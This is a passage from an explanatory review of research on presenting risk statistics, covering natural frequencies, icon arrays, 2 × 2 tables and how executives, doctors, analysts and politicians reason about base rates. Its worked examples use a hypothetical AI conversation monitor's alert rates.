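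Those participants were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the effect has been weaker elsewhere. McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, found that the two versions differed in their statistics as well as in the mention of cysts, so they gave everyone the same figures and varied only the explanation. In their first experiment, where people also had to do a second task, the explanation did not produce more correct answers, though it may have reduced base-rate neglect. It did help in the next two experiments, which had no second task, but fewer people succeeded than in the original study.

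For the monitor, a causal explanation might be that most false alarms come from people writing crime fiction. This explanation adds one clause and tells a board something useful about the harmless conversations, but on this evidence it would be unwise to rely on it to correct the board's arithmetic.

### Why "3 in 100" is not a natural frequency

In 2011, two medical publications appeared to contradict each other. A review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of health research, concluded that patients and professionals understood natural frequencies better than probabilities. A trial in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for describing the benefits and harms of treatments.

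Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, traced the conflict to a definition. The trial had compared statements such as "2% of people who took the drug had diarrhoea" with statements such as "20 in every 1,000 people", which were labelled natural frequencies. In Gigerenzer's terms, these are simple frequencies. A natural frequency counts cases in which two things are both true, such as women who have cancer and test positive. Natural frequencies spare readers a multiplication, but understanding a single risk doesn't require one.

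A definition like this could be used to dismiss any unwelcome result. Pighin and colleagues anticipated that by using the same problems as Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger. But the distinction seems fair for the 2011 trial, since it follows from the explanation Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave in 1995.

Whether people understand a plain risk better as a frequency or as a percentage is a separate question. Brase asked people to rate the clarity of statements such as "one of every 100 Americans will have been exposed to Flu strain X". Barbey and Sloman report that the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.98 for frequencies and 3.89 for percentages, which was not a reliable difference. Small risks seemed more serious as frequencies, but people were willing to spend about the same share of a health budget on them in either format. Barbey and Sloman took these results as evidence about natural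 frequencies, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's commentary rightly objected that they were not. The results are still useful for briefings on AI risk, because many of the numbers in them are plain risks. "Testers succeeded in 3% of attempts" is probably about as clear as "3 in 100 attempts", though ratings show only how clear people think a number is.

The "1 in X" version of the frequency format needs more care. Psychologists have reported that people judge a risk of 1 in 200 to be larger than the same risk written as 5 in 1,000, although later work found this effect to be smaller than it first appeared. The "1 in X" format also makes risks harder to compare, because a larger number means a smaller risk. In the numeracy test that Pighin and colleagues gave their participants, 98% could pick the largest of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but only 66% could turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage,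 even though the group scored high overall. A report that describes one monitor's alerts as "1 in 112 real" and another's as "0.4% real" therefore requires a conversion that many readers will get wrong. Writing the two rates as "9 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000" avoids that conversion.

### Readers who are poor with numbers

Chapman and Liu found that natural frequencies mainly helped the more numerate students, although the format is meant to help people who struggle with percentages. Johnson and Tubau list seven studies of how numeracy or education relates to performance with natural frequencies. Five found that more numerate or more educated people did better, and the other two found this under some conditions. The pattern is less consistent when the information is given as percentages.

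Part of the difference may arise because the percentage problems are so hard. Fenwick and colleagues point out that when almost everyone fails, a measure of ability has few successes to predict. Numeracy can then seem to matter only for natural frequencies, simply because only those problems are easy enough for some people to solve.

There is also evidence that less numerate readers can benefit. The 2009 study reported that they did, but it used the 5% cutoff. A more informative earlier experiment, by Johnson and Tubau, found that numeracy predicted success with natural frequencies when the text was complicated but not when it was short and simple. Together with the wording experiments, this suggests that long sentences are part of what makes natural frequencies hard for these readers.

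In one version of Ayal and Beyth-Marom's experiments, participants learned the percentage of people with a given result who did not have the condition, such as 92%, and had only to subtract it from 100 to find the percentage who did. Nearly 80% of the more numerate participants and around 60% of the less numerate got it right. When they had to give the answer as a count instead, accuracy fell to about 70% among the more numerate and about 34% among the less numerate. People who are poor with numbers can evidently use a percentage if they need only one simple step to get the answer from it.

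### Stating the answer outright

A presenter who already knows the positive predictive value can remove the last step as well, as Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich advise.

*Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* helps explain why the calculation is so awkward. In a table with columns for harmful and harmless conversations and rows for flagged and unflagged ones, sensitivity and the false positive rate describe the columns, but a question about alerts concerns the flagged row. Natural frequencies in their usual form also follow the columns, although they supply the two counts the reader needs from that row. Stating the total number of alerts and how many are real gives the reader the flagged row from the start.

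Experiments that organize the facts in the same way as the question offer some support. In the second experiment of *Reference Dependence in Bayesian Reasoning*, at least 80% of answers were correct in every such condition except one, which asked about a new sample of people. But the benefit was weak in the first experiment and disappeared in versions that gave only the size of the whole population or no group size. Participants still had to find the answer themselves, so these experiments are indirect evidence about what happens when a presenter supplies it.

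The main argument for natural frequencies is that they make the positive predictive value easier to calculate. If the presenter states that value, the audience only has to understand a single risk, so "0.9% of alerts are real" and "9 in 1,000 alerts are real" should work about equally well.

The strongest reason for hesitation is that a positive predictive value holds only for a particular base rate, which was also the problem with the test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations. If 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, the same monitor would have a positive predictive value of 48%, and a vendor could quote that figure to a company where less than 1% of alerts would be real. The figure also doesn't account for missed cases. A monitor with a stricter threshold might flag only 10 conversations in a million, 9 of them harmful. The company could then report that 90% of its alerts were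 real, even though the monitor missed 91 of the 100 harmful conversations.

A bare answer is also difficult to check. The company chooses the base rate behind it, and a regulator who sees only the result can't redo the sum with a different one. None of this is a reason to go back to giving the sensitivity and the false positive rate on their own. It is a reason to attach the base rate to the stated figure, keep the counts underneath, and show what would happen if the base rate changed:

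> We estimate that 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. At that rate, 9 of every 1,000 alerts are real. If harmful conversations were ten times as common, about 83 would be.

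## Icon arrays and other pictures

A picture can show the base rate and the positive predictive value together, so that readers only have to count. One of the most common designs is the icon array, a grid with one small symbol for each case. To show test results, a designer marks the symbols in two ways, for example by filling in those for real cases and outlining those the test flagged.

The grid below does this for a problem about an invented infection. The psychologist Brase wrote the problem, and Sirota, Kostovičová and Juanchich reused it in *The effect of iconicity of visual displays on statistical reasoning* (2013). Of 100 people, 6 are infected, and 4 of those 6 test positive. Of the 94 healthy people, 16 also test positive. An X is an infected person, an o is a healthy person, and parentheses mean a positive test.

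```
(X)(X)(X)(X)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)
(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)(o)
 X  X  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o
```

Counting every X gives the base rate, 6 in 100. To find the positive predictive value, a reader looks only at the top two rows, where 4 of the 20 people who tested positive have an X. The third row starts with the two infected people the test missed.

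Natural frequencies still require readers to add, but with an icon array they only need to know what to count and then count it. If that is why arrays help, they should work even for people who can barely do arithmetic.

### Children, patients and doctors

Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, tested this on schoolchildren in Berlin who had never had a lesson on probability. One of their six problems was about a school of witchcraft with 20 students. Five students have a magic wand, and 4 of those 5 also have a magic hat. Of the 15 without a wand, 12 have a hat. The children had to say how many of the students with a hat have a wand, and only "4 out of 16" counted as correct. Every child read the problem in natural frequencies, and about half of them also got an icon array. These are the shares of problems solved across two studies, with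 125 second-graders and 117 fourth-graders:

| | Text only | Text and icon array |
|---|---|---|
| Second grade (about 7 years old) | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth grade (about 9 years old) | 34% | 59% |

Children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, solved half of the problems with arrays, about as many as other children. The problems for these age groups used no number larger than 30, so a child could count every symbol in a few seconds.

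Icon arrays have helped adults too. Brase showed some participants drawings of people in a grid, and others overlapping circles that stood for the infected and the people who tested positive. According to Sirota, Kostovičová and Juanchich, 47.6% of participants with the grids answered correctly, compared with 23.6% of those with the circles. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that Brase's participants also did better with icon arrays than with no picture.

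The studies closest to professional use come from Spain. In one of them, *Visual representation of statistical information improves diagnostic inferences*, Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage (2013) gave 81 doctors and 81 patients the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate of three medical tests. Half of the participants got natural frequencies and the rest got probabilities, and half of each group also got a picture. The picture improved accuracy even for people who already had natural frequencies. Doctors did better than patients, but they were also better with numbers, and the difference disappeared once Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage allowed for numerical skill.

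In a follow-up study, *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration*, Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage (2015) recruited 108 hospital patients with an average age of 52, most of whom had not gone to university. All read natural frequencies about a mammogram, a test for colon cancer and a genetic test for diabetes. Those who also got a grid of squares answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 32% for those who had only the text. Most of the gain came from patients who were poor with numbers, and the others improved only slightly.

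Garcia-Retamero and colleagues accepted any answer within one percentage point of the correct one, which was generous on one of the three problems. In the diabetes problem, the correct answer was just under 1% and the base rate was 0.5%, so a patient who repeated the base rate would have been marked correct. The same rule applied to both groups, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either success rate.

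Patients also guessed how many of their three answers were right. On average they thought 72% were, whether or not they had seen a grid. Patients with a grid answered more accurately, so they were less overconfident. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suggest that the grid improved their answers by making them better judges of their own understanding. This is hard to establish from their data, because they measured overconfidence as estimated accuracy minus actual accuracy. Anything that raised accuracy without changing the estimates would have reduced it.

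### Experiments where pictures added little

Sirota, Kostovičová and Juanchich ran two studies with conflicting results. In the first, 318 online workers solved the infection problem with text alone or with one of four pictures. Each picture was a grid or a pair of circles, containing either dots or small human figures. About 43% solved the problem with text alone and 38% with a picture, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

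The second study used harder text. The original version asked for the number of positive results and then for the number of those that were real infections. The new version asked a single question and used conditional sentences ("if a person is infected..."). Of 259 Slovak students, 1.6% of those given text alone solved the problem, compared with 25% of those who also had a picture of circles filled with dots, human figures or real plastic figurines.

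Whether the symbols looked like people made no difference in either study. As far as accuracy is concerned, designers can therefore use plain squares to represent conversations or alerts.

*Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues, 2023) summarizes other online studies, which have produced mixed results. Micallef and colleagues found that adding a picture to a text made no measurable difference until they removed the numbers from the text. Ottley and colleagues found no reliable overall difference, but people with high spatial ability, which researchers test by asking them to imagine folding and unfolding paper, did better with a picture alone than with text alone. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* also describes a study by Khan and colleagues in which only 20% of people solved the mammography problem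 and pictures did not significantly help.

Bancilhon and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with 299 and 152 online workers in the United States. Each person got a text, an icon array or both. Some also had to remember a pattern of four dots while solving the problem, which was meant to use up some of their attention but turned out not to affect accuracy. These are the shares of people who got the exact answer:

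| | Text | Icon array | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 32% | 43% | 49% |
| First experiment, with memory task | 34% | 57% | 39% |
| Second experiment | 22% | 47% | 42% |
| Second experiment, with memory task | 26% | 42% | 52% |

None of the differences in the first experiment were statistically significant, and in each row of the second only one of the two was. But the groups were small, many with around 50 people, and both conditions with an array did better than text in all four rows. In the first experiment, people who used only text also made larger errors. Bancilhon and colleagues describe the effect of format on accuracy as small, but a gain of 5 to 26 percentage points would matter a good deal to someone writing a briefing. The gain is also consistent with the 2017 meta-analysis, in which a visual aid added 22 or 23 points.

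The wording of the text probably explains part of the conflict. The patients in Spain read sentences such as "80 of every 100 such women will have a positive result", the standard wording that later confused so many of the British panel. A picture may help in the same way as clearer text, by showing which group each number belongs to. If so, it would help the Spanish patients and the Slovak students, but not online workers whose text was already clear. This cannot be the full explanation, because the people in Bancilhon's experiments had a clear text and a two-step question and still seemed to benefit from an array.

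Micallef's result suggests another possibility, that readers who see numbers in a text start calculating with them and never use the picture. Bancilhon and colleagues expected text with a picture to strain people more than a picture alone, but it did not. Among people with poor working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), those who had both reported less frustration and time pressure than those who had only text. There seems to be no good reason to leave the numbers out of a briefing, where readers will want to quote them.

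The effect of an array also varied by reader. Working memory mattered most when people had only text. In Bancilhon's first experiment, people with low working memory scores made smaller errors with an array than with text, while people with high scores did about equally well with any format. The patients in Spain showed a similar pattern for numerical skill. A board of engineers and accountants might therefore gain less from an array than these averages suggest. But Ottley's results point to readers who are good with shapes as the ones who benefit, and a presenter rarely knows which kind of reader is in the room.

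### Trees, tables and squares

An icon array is one of several ways to draw the four groups that a test creates. *How to Improve Performance in Bayesian Inference Tasks* (Böcherer-Linder and Eichler, 2019) compared it with four others, using 688 students at the University of Kassel who were training to teach mathematics in primary schools. Each student worked on four problems with one type of diagram. Apart from the total, the counts appeared only in the diagram, so students had to use it. To be correct, an answer had to be the exact fraction.

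| Diagram | What it looks like | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 table | Four counts in a table, with totals | 69.0% |
| Icon array | One symbol per case, in four blocks | 63.9% |
| Unit square | A square cut into four rectangles, each as large as its share of the cases | 56.5% |
| Double tree | A tree with extra branches that lead from the four groups to all positives and all negatives | 50.8% |
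| Tree | All cases split into infected and healthy, then each of those by test result | 32.2% |

The ordinary tree did worse than every other diagram, plausibly because it splits the people who tested positive between two branches, one for infected people and one for healthy people. The question is about everyone who tested positive, and the tree never shows them as one group. The double tree adds branches that group people by test result, and success rose by almost 19 points.

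The unit square, which is roughly a 2 × 2 table with the groups drawn to scale, did worse than the table. This could be partly because the table printed the totals and the square did not. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler think this is unlikely, because unit squares with and without some of the totals had produced similar results in their research.

Icon arrays beat the unit square by 7 points, a small effect that was only just statistically significant. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* overstates this difference when it reports that participants with arrays "greatly outperformed" those with unit squares. The table's 5-point lead over the icon array was not reliable. The safest reading is that tables and icon arrays are about equally good, and that both are better than trees of either kind.

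Böcherer-Linder and Eichler did not include a group without a diagram, because earlier studies had found that each of the five diagrams was better than no diagram. Their experiment therefore ranks the diagrams but can't show how much any of them adds to a text. Even the tree may be worth including, because in an experiment by Binder and colleagues described in the same review, participants answered faster with a tree than with text alone. They were most efficient when the tree contained natural frequencies.

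The format of the numbers inside a diagram matters as well. The review reports another experiment by Binder and colleagues, which used tables, trees and text. Success was 42% when these contained natural frequencies and 5% when they contained probabilities. Putting a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% into a table is unlikely to help anyone find the positive predictive value.

Asking the audience which picture it likes is not a good way to choose one. Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) found in *The Lure of Beauty* that people pick charts and numbers largely because they look attractive, not because they are easy to understand.

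### How accurately people read a grid

People who glance at an icon array judge how much of the grid is filled instead of counting the symbols, and the arrangement of the filled symbols can mislead them. In *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays*, Xiong, Sarvghad and colleagues (2022) showed 49 students grids of 100 squares for one second each and asked what percentage was black. The average error was 0.2 percentage points when the black squares filled the grid from the top or in alternate rows. On average, students guessed 1.9 points too high when the black squares were clustered in the center, 3.0 points too low when they lined the edges, and 1.9 points too low when they were scattered at random.

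Scattered grids are somewhat popular in journalism. Some election forecasts try to make uncertainty feel real with a "risk theatre", in which randomly colored seats stand for a win by one candidate or the other and readers imagine buying a ticket. But in an experiment with 800 online workers, Xiong and colleagues found that people looking at scattered grids slightly overestimated the share of filled squares when it was below 20%, underestimated it between 20% and 60%, and overestimated it again up to about 90%.

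The range below 20% matters most for rare harms, and other evidence also shows that scattering the symbols inflates a risk in that range. In *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022) showed 218 students grids with 5% to 25% of the symbols in red. Students who saw scattered red symbols gave higher estimates than students who saw them grouped together. The gap kept growing up to 25%, which doesn't fit the pattern Xiong and colleagues found. In *Probability overestimation induced by icon arrays*, Nagaya and Shimizu (2024) also report that people overestimate probabilities shown in arrays.

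These errors are small, and the people who made them had about a second to look at the grid and no number to read. Printing the percentage next to the grid, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, should remove most of the problem. Filling the grid from the top takes no extra work and makes it harder for a presenter to exaggerate or downplay a risk through the layout.

### Understanding a risk and deciding about it

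Most experiments on arrays ask people for a number. Price and colleagues tested whether arrays lead to better decisions by having students play 75 rounds of a computer game. In each round, a student could pass or try to defuse a bomb. A successful attempt earned 10 points, and an explosion lost a larger number. The chance of an explosion ranged from 5% to 25%, and the size of the loss varied so that some attempts were worthwhile on average and others were not. With a 5% chance of an explosion, for example, an attempt gains 5 points on average if the loss is 90 points, and loses 5 points on average if the loss is 290.

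In the first experiment, with 88 students, those who saw the chance of an explosion as a percentage ended with an average of 7 points, while those who saw it as a scattered array ended with an average of −11. In the second, with 113 students, the averages were −34 with percentages, −6 with grouped arrays and 15 with scattered arrays. Individual scores varied by about 150 points around these averages, so none of the differences is reliable. Students with arrays were no better at telling good risks from bad ones.

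The scattered arrays did change behavior in the second experiment. Students who saw them took fewer risks, especially when an explosion was relatively likely, but they avoided good risks as well as bad ones. Price and colleagues note that this could be useful to someone who just wants people to take fewer risks. It would be a poor result for a company deciding whether to release a model or a regulator deciding whether to stop it, since either may need to accept some risks and refuse others.

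The game was a limited test of icon arrays. It gave students a single risk, with no base rate to combine with a test result, and percentages of 5% and above are easy to understand without a picture. Students also found out at once whether the bomb had exploded, which may have influenced their next choice more than the arrays did. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that a clearer picture of a risk automatically produces a better decision about it.

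### Events too rare for a grid

A grid of 100 squares cannot show anything rarer than 1 in 100. The conversation monitor from the earlier examples looks for harms that occur in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so an array needs 10,000 squares to include one harmful conversation. On a printed page with 17 by 25 centimeters of usable space, each square would be about 2 millimeters wide. The squares would be legible, but the reader would have to find one marked square among thousands.

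An array showing the monitor's performance needs even more squares, one for each of the 100,000 conversations in the earlier board report, where the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones. On the same page, each square would be about two thirds of a millimeter wide. Children found arrays easy because they could count the icons, but nobody would count this many tiny squares.

One option is to draw only the alerts. The monitor raises about 1,009 alerts per 100,000 conversations, so a grid of roughly 1,000 squares with 9 filled in would show that fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. The grid takes up only a few centimeters of a page, but like a positive predictive value quoted alone, it leaves out the base rate and the real case the monitor missed.

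A nested grid would restore some of that. The first grid has 100 squares, each standing for 1,000 conversations, and one square is outlined to represent the roughly 1% that the monitor flags. An enlarged copy of that square shows its 1,000 conversations individually, with the 9 harmful ones filled in. A note under the first grid covers the other 99 squares, which contain one harmful conversation that the monitor missed. Together, the two grids need 1,100 squares instead of 100,000.

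Evidence from ordinary arrays doesn't settle whether readers would understand a nested grid. Xiong and Price and their colleagues used only grids of 100. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues used problems about 10,000 people and mention that scales with a magnifying lens can help to show small numbers, but those scales display one small risk, not the result of a test. Here a square means 1,000 conversations in one grid and a single conversation in the other. A reader who misses this would conclude that 9 in 1,000 of all conversations are harmful, which is 90 times too many. A designer who uses a nested grid should label both scales and test it on a few readers first.

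A 2 × 2 table avoids the problem, because it takes the same space however rare the harm is:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The first row gives the positive predictive value, 9 out of 1,009, and the bottom row gives the base rate, 10 out of 100,000. The table was also the most successful diagram among the trainee teachers in Kassel, though they worked with much smaller numbers. For harms as rare as these, a table is probably better than any grid.

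## Tests on professionals, officials and readers of AI reports

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of online panels, and most of the problems were about illness. A director who reads a report on an AI monitor is older, has seen many more tables of figures and may have to defend a decision based on the report. The format should matter less to such readers if experience helps them cope with percentages, but years of working with numbers may not teach anyone to calculate a positive predictive value. Researchers have tested managers, doctors, intelligence analysts and politicians, though on material that has little to do with AI.

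### Managers

The study with participants most like a company board comes from Switzerland. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, tested 259 management students and 181 executives taking management courses. Sixty-one of the executives were on a competitive program for senior managers, and many of these were directors or vice-presidents.

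Everyone had seven minutes for two business problems, either both in percentages or both in natural frequencies. In one problem, a manufacturer gets 30% of its material from supplier A and the rest from supplier B. Of A's material, 15% is defective, compared with 10% of B's. What is the chance that a defective item came from A? In natural frequencies, 300 of 1,000 items come from A and 45 of those are defective, as are 70 of the 700 from B, so the answer is 45 out of 115, or 39%. Participants could use a calculator or leave the answer as a fraction. These are the shares of correct answers:

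| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Management students | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| Junior managers | 28.6% | 39.5% |
| Senior managers | 22.6% | 30.0% |
| All executives | 26.6% | 36.2% |

Natural frequencies clearly helped the students. The executives did about 10 points better with them, but the benefit could have been anywhere from none to large. The regression results imply that natural frequencies multiplied the executives' odds of a correct answer by about 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.8. The executives benefited less than the students, a statistically significant difference that arose mainly because the executives were already better with percentages.

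Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet suggest that executives may have relied on intuition from similar problems at work, while students had to calculate, but they call this "highly speculative". Another 2015 article, *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues), lists managers among the groups for whom the benefit has been replicated. The benefit was replicated in the sample as a whole, but three fifths of that sample were students.

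When problems used percentages, 11% of the executives' answers wrongly repeated the base rate and 6% repeated the sensitivity. With natural frequencies, these shares were 2% and 15%. Another 11% of the answers to natural-frequency problems gave the share of all items that were both defective and from supplier A, or the equivalent in the other problems. For the conversation monitor, where 0.9% of alerts are real, a director who repeated the sensitivity would believe that 90% are real, and one who made the last mistake would believe that 0.009% are.

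Across the whole sample, most wrong answers were too low, whereas people usually overestimate the risk in medical problems. The difference is probably because the business problems had base rates of 20% to 60% and weak tests. The high base rates are also the study's main weakness as a guide to AI risks, because it did not test how executives handle a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

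Some background in statistics might not have helped. Of 91 students who answered questions about Bayes' theorem, 69% had heard of it and 12% could write it down. Neither group did reliably better on the problems than the other students, although a sample of 91 could easily be too small to reveal a modest advantage.

### Doctors and combined tests

Doctors benefited much more from natural frequencies when judging a rare condition. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 24 experienced physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. The base rate was 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false positive rate 3%, so the correct answer was about 5%. The physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one was right or close. When another 24 physicians got the same facts in natural frequencies, 16 found the correct answer.

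The groups were small, but a difference of 15 people out of 24 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors may have gained more than the Swiss executives because so few doctors could solve the percentage version. The two experiments also used different problems and allowed different amounts of time, so they can't show whether profession affected the gain.

Real evidence is often more complicated than one test with two possible results. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues gave 64 advanced medical students in Berlin four harder problems, two stated in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. In one problem, a mammogram could be positive, negative or unclear. In another, a test could detect two diseases, and the other two problems combined the results of two or three tests. On average, the students answered 7% of the problems correctly with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies.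 They worked without calculators and took about an hour in total.

AI companies can face a problem of the same kind when they check a monitor's alerts with a second program. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With percentages, a reader has to apply Bayes' theorem twice. With natural frequencies, the description can follow the conversations from one stage to the next:

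> Of every 1,000,000 conversations, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of these 100, and the second check confirms 81 of the 90. The monitor also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, and the second check confirms 100 of the 9,999.

Of the 181 conversations that both programs flag, 81 (45%) are harmful. The second check makes alerts roughly fifty times as likely to be real, but it misses another 9 harmful conversations.

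This result assumes that the second check's 1% false positive rate, measured on ordinary conversations, also holds for harmless conversations that the monitor has already flagged. It may not, because crime fiction that triggers the monitor could easily trigger the second check too. If the second check confirmed 20% of the 9,999 false alarms, only about 4% of the remaining alerts would be real. The assumption is easier to notice when the rate is written as "100 of the 9,999" instead of 1%, because the count refers explicitly to flagged conversations and a careful reader can ask whether anyone has measured it.

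The Berlin experiment has a related flaw in its problem about a mammogram and an ultrasound. The probability version gave the ultrasound's error rates for women with and without cancer, so readers had to assume that these rates also applied to women who had already had a positive mammogram. The natural-frequency version gave the counts for those women directly. Some of its advantage (38% correct, compared with 6%) may therefore come from the extra information rather than the format.

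### Teaching readers to convert percentages

Even if one company changes how it writes its reports, a regulator will still receive percentages from many others. One solution is to teach the regulator's staff to convert these percentages.

In a second experiment, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues gave 78 other medical students a two-page sheet that explained how to solve the ordinary mammography problem. The students kept the sheet while they worked on two of the harder problems. These are the shares of correct answers:

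| What the sheet taught | Format of the test problems | Unclear test results | Two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put percentages into Bayes' theorem | Percentages | 18% | 22% |
| Convert percentages into natural frequencies and draw a tree | Percentages | 40% | 40% |
| Draw a tree from natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 73% | 81% |

Students who learned to convert probabilities into natural frequencies did about twice as well as those who learned the formula, and students who were given natural frequencies from the start did best. Each group had only about 26 students, and no group worked without a sheet, so the gain from teaching can only be estimated by comparison with the first experiment.

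A much larger study, *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023), tested 577 final-year medical students in Berlin immediately before and after a one-hour class. The students learned to turn percentages into a tree of natural frequencies and practiced on real medical tests. The questions before and after the class were not about medicine. One gave percentages and asked how likely a poisonous mushroom was to be red, and the other gave counts and asked how likely a man from a small town was to sing in a choir.

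| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages (mushrooms) | 36% | 64% |
| Natural frequencies (choir) | 68% | 89% |

Participants who saw natural frequencies but took no class did about as well as those who took a class and saw percentages. Feufel and colleagues conclude that it is best to use natural frequencies and also teach the class, and they want policy makers to require natural frequencies in the manuals for medical tests. A similar rule for AI evaluations would save readers from converting percentages themselves, but the study is too different from AI reports to show how well the rule would work.

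The comparison between formats is not quite fair. The mushroom question may have been harder because it had three colors where the choir question had two sexes, as Feufel and colleagues acknowledge. The study also had no group that took the test twice without a class, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same two questions again an hour later. This seems unlikely to explain a rise of 28 points, since nobody would learn the method from failing at it once.

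Neither Berlin study shows whether the skill lasts. The best evidence on that is an older experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, which Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues summarize. People who learned from a computer tutorial to convert probabilities into natural frequencies got about 90% of problems right both immediately afterward and five weeks later. People who learned the formula fell from about 65% to about 20%.

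Like AI regulators, intelligence analysts have to judge threats from incomplete evidence that others have collected. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school before and after a short tutorial on natural-frequency trees. Most of the trainees were given tutorial examples about identifying insurgents.

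The test problems described a population split equally between groups A and B. In one problem, 42% of group A and 2% of group B had some attribute, such as being a smoker. The trainees learned that a particular person had the attribute and estimated the probability that this person belonged to each group. The correct answers are 95% for A and 5% for B. Someone who just repeats the given percentages answers 42% and 2%, which add up to 44% instead of 100%, even though the person must belong to one of the two groups.

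On problems like this one, where the two given percentages added up to less than 100%, the trainees' answers added up to 83% on average before the tutorial and 95% after it. Their estimates also moved closer to the correct values. The trainees also had to say which group they thought each person belonged to. Only 53% always chose the group they had rated more likely before the tutorial, compared with 83% afterward. Almost half had therefore contradicted their own estimates at least once before the tutorial, which is a reason to check officials' decisions as well as their estimates.

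The study is weak evidence about base rates, though. Both groups were always the same size, so ignoring the base rate did not make a trainee's answers less accurate. The tutorial taught trainees to combine two pieces of evidence, but the test could not show whether they also learned to notice when one group is much rarer. The study had no comparison group, and the second test came immediately after the tutorial.

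Mandel also doubts that analysts could use the method often, because intelligence reports mostly express uncertainty in words and rarely put numbers on the evidence. But when a company reports its monitor's error rates, an AI regulator can use the method to redo the company's calculation with a different base rate.

### Politicians

Ministers and elected representatives rarely see error rates. They are more likely to hear about one alarming case or a number of incidents. *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, by Vis and Stolwijk, examined how politicians react to such information. The participants were 211 local councilors from 27 of the larger Dutch municipalities, along with a group of university students.

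Several of the scenarios tested representativeness, the shortcut that Kahneman and Tversky blamed for base-rate neglect. In one, participants read about a woman who fitted the stereotype of a feminist. Both groups tended to rank "bank employee and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than one of its two parts. The combination cannot be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits each part. Both groups also judged an earthquake in the province of Groningen to be more likely than a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern half of the Netherlands, which includes Groningen. The province is well known for earthquakes, so the narrower event was easier to picture. Neither group made the error in a third scenario, about a terrorist attack putting a municipality in the headlines.

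Readers of an AI briefing could make the same mistake. "A terrorist group uses a chatbot to design a pathogen" may sound more likely than "someone uses a chatbot to cause serious harm", although the second includes the first. This is a guess based on the Dutch results, since none of the scenarios mentioned AI.

The scenario closest to an incident report was about people who cause a nuisance in the municipality. Some participants read that there were 23 such people and others that there were 53. A policing expert had told the researchers that 23 was average for a municipality of this size and 53 would be a record. Students who read "53" considered the problem more important and set aside a larger budget for it than students who read "23". Councilors who read "53" did neither. Yet when asked directly, the councilors agreed that the budget should depend on the number.

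Vis and Stolwijk suggest that councilors set budgets routinely and may do so without much thought, while the students had to think harder. Another possibility is that the number meant little without a comparison, since each councilor saw only one figure and few people know how many troublemakers a municipality normally has. If that is the reason, a report of 53 incidents should also include the usual number, 23. Nobody tested this in the experiment, but adding the comparison takes only one short sentence.

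Councilors with longer service did no better, though too few gave their length of service for this to be strong evidence. Those who spoke for their party on public safety did no better either. The councilors were part-time politicians, and only about one in five of those invited took part. The most important limitation is that no scenario combined a base rate with a test result, so the experiment doesn't measure base-rate neglect itself. It shows only that politicians use the shortcut that can lead to it.

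Vis and Stolwijk summarize a meta-analysis by Kertzer that also suggests politicians react much like everyone else. Across many paired experiments, elites and the general public usually responded in similar ways. The differences were mostly in attitudes, and mostly arose because elites were older, better educated and more often male. This makes it more reasonable to apply results from the public to officials. Such results will not always carry over, however, since the Swiss executives differed from students on the kind of problem that matters here.

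### Rates per thousand and per million

Even when officials see a rate, its denominator can influence them. Judging a risk by the number of bad events, and not by the total they are out of, is called denominator neglect or ratio bias. In a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice the first.

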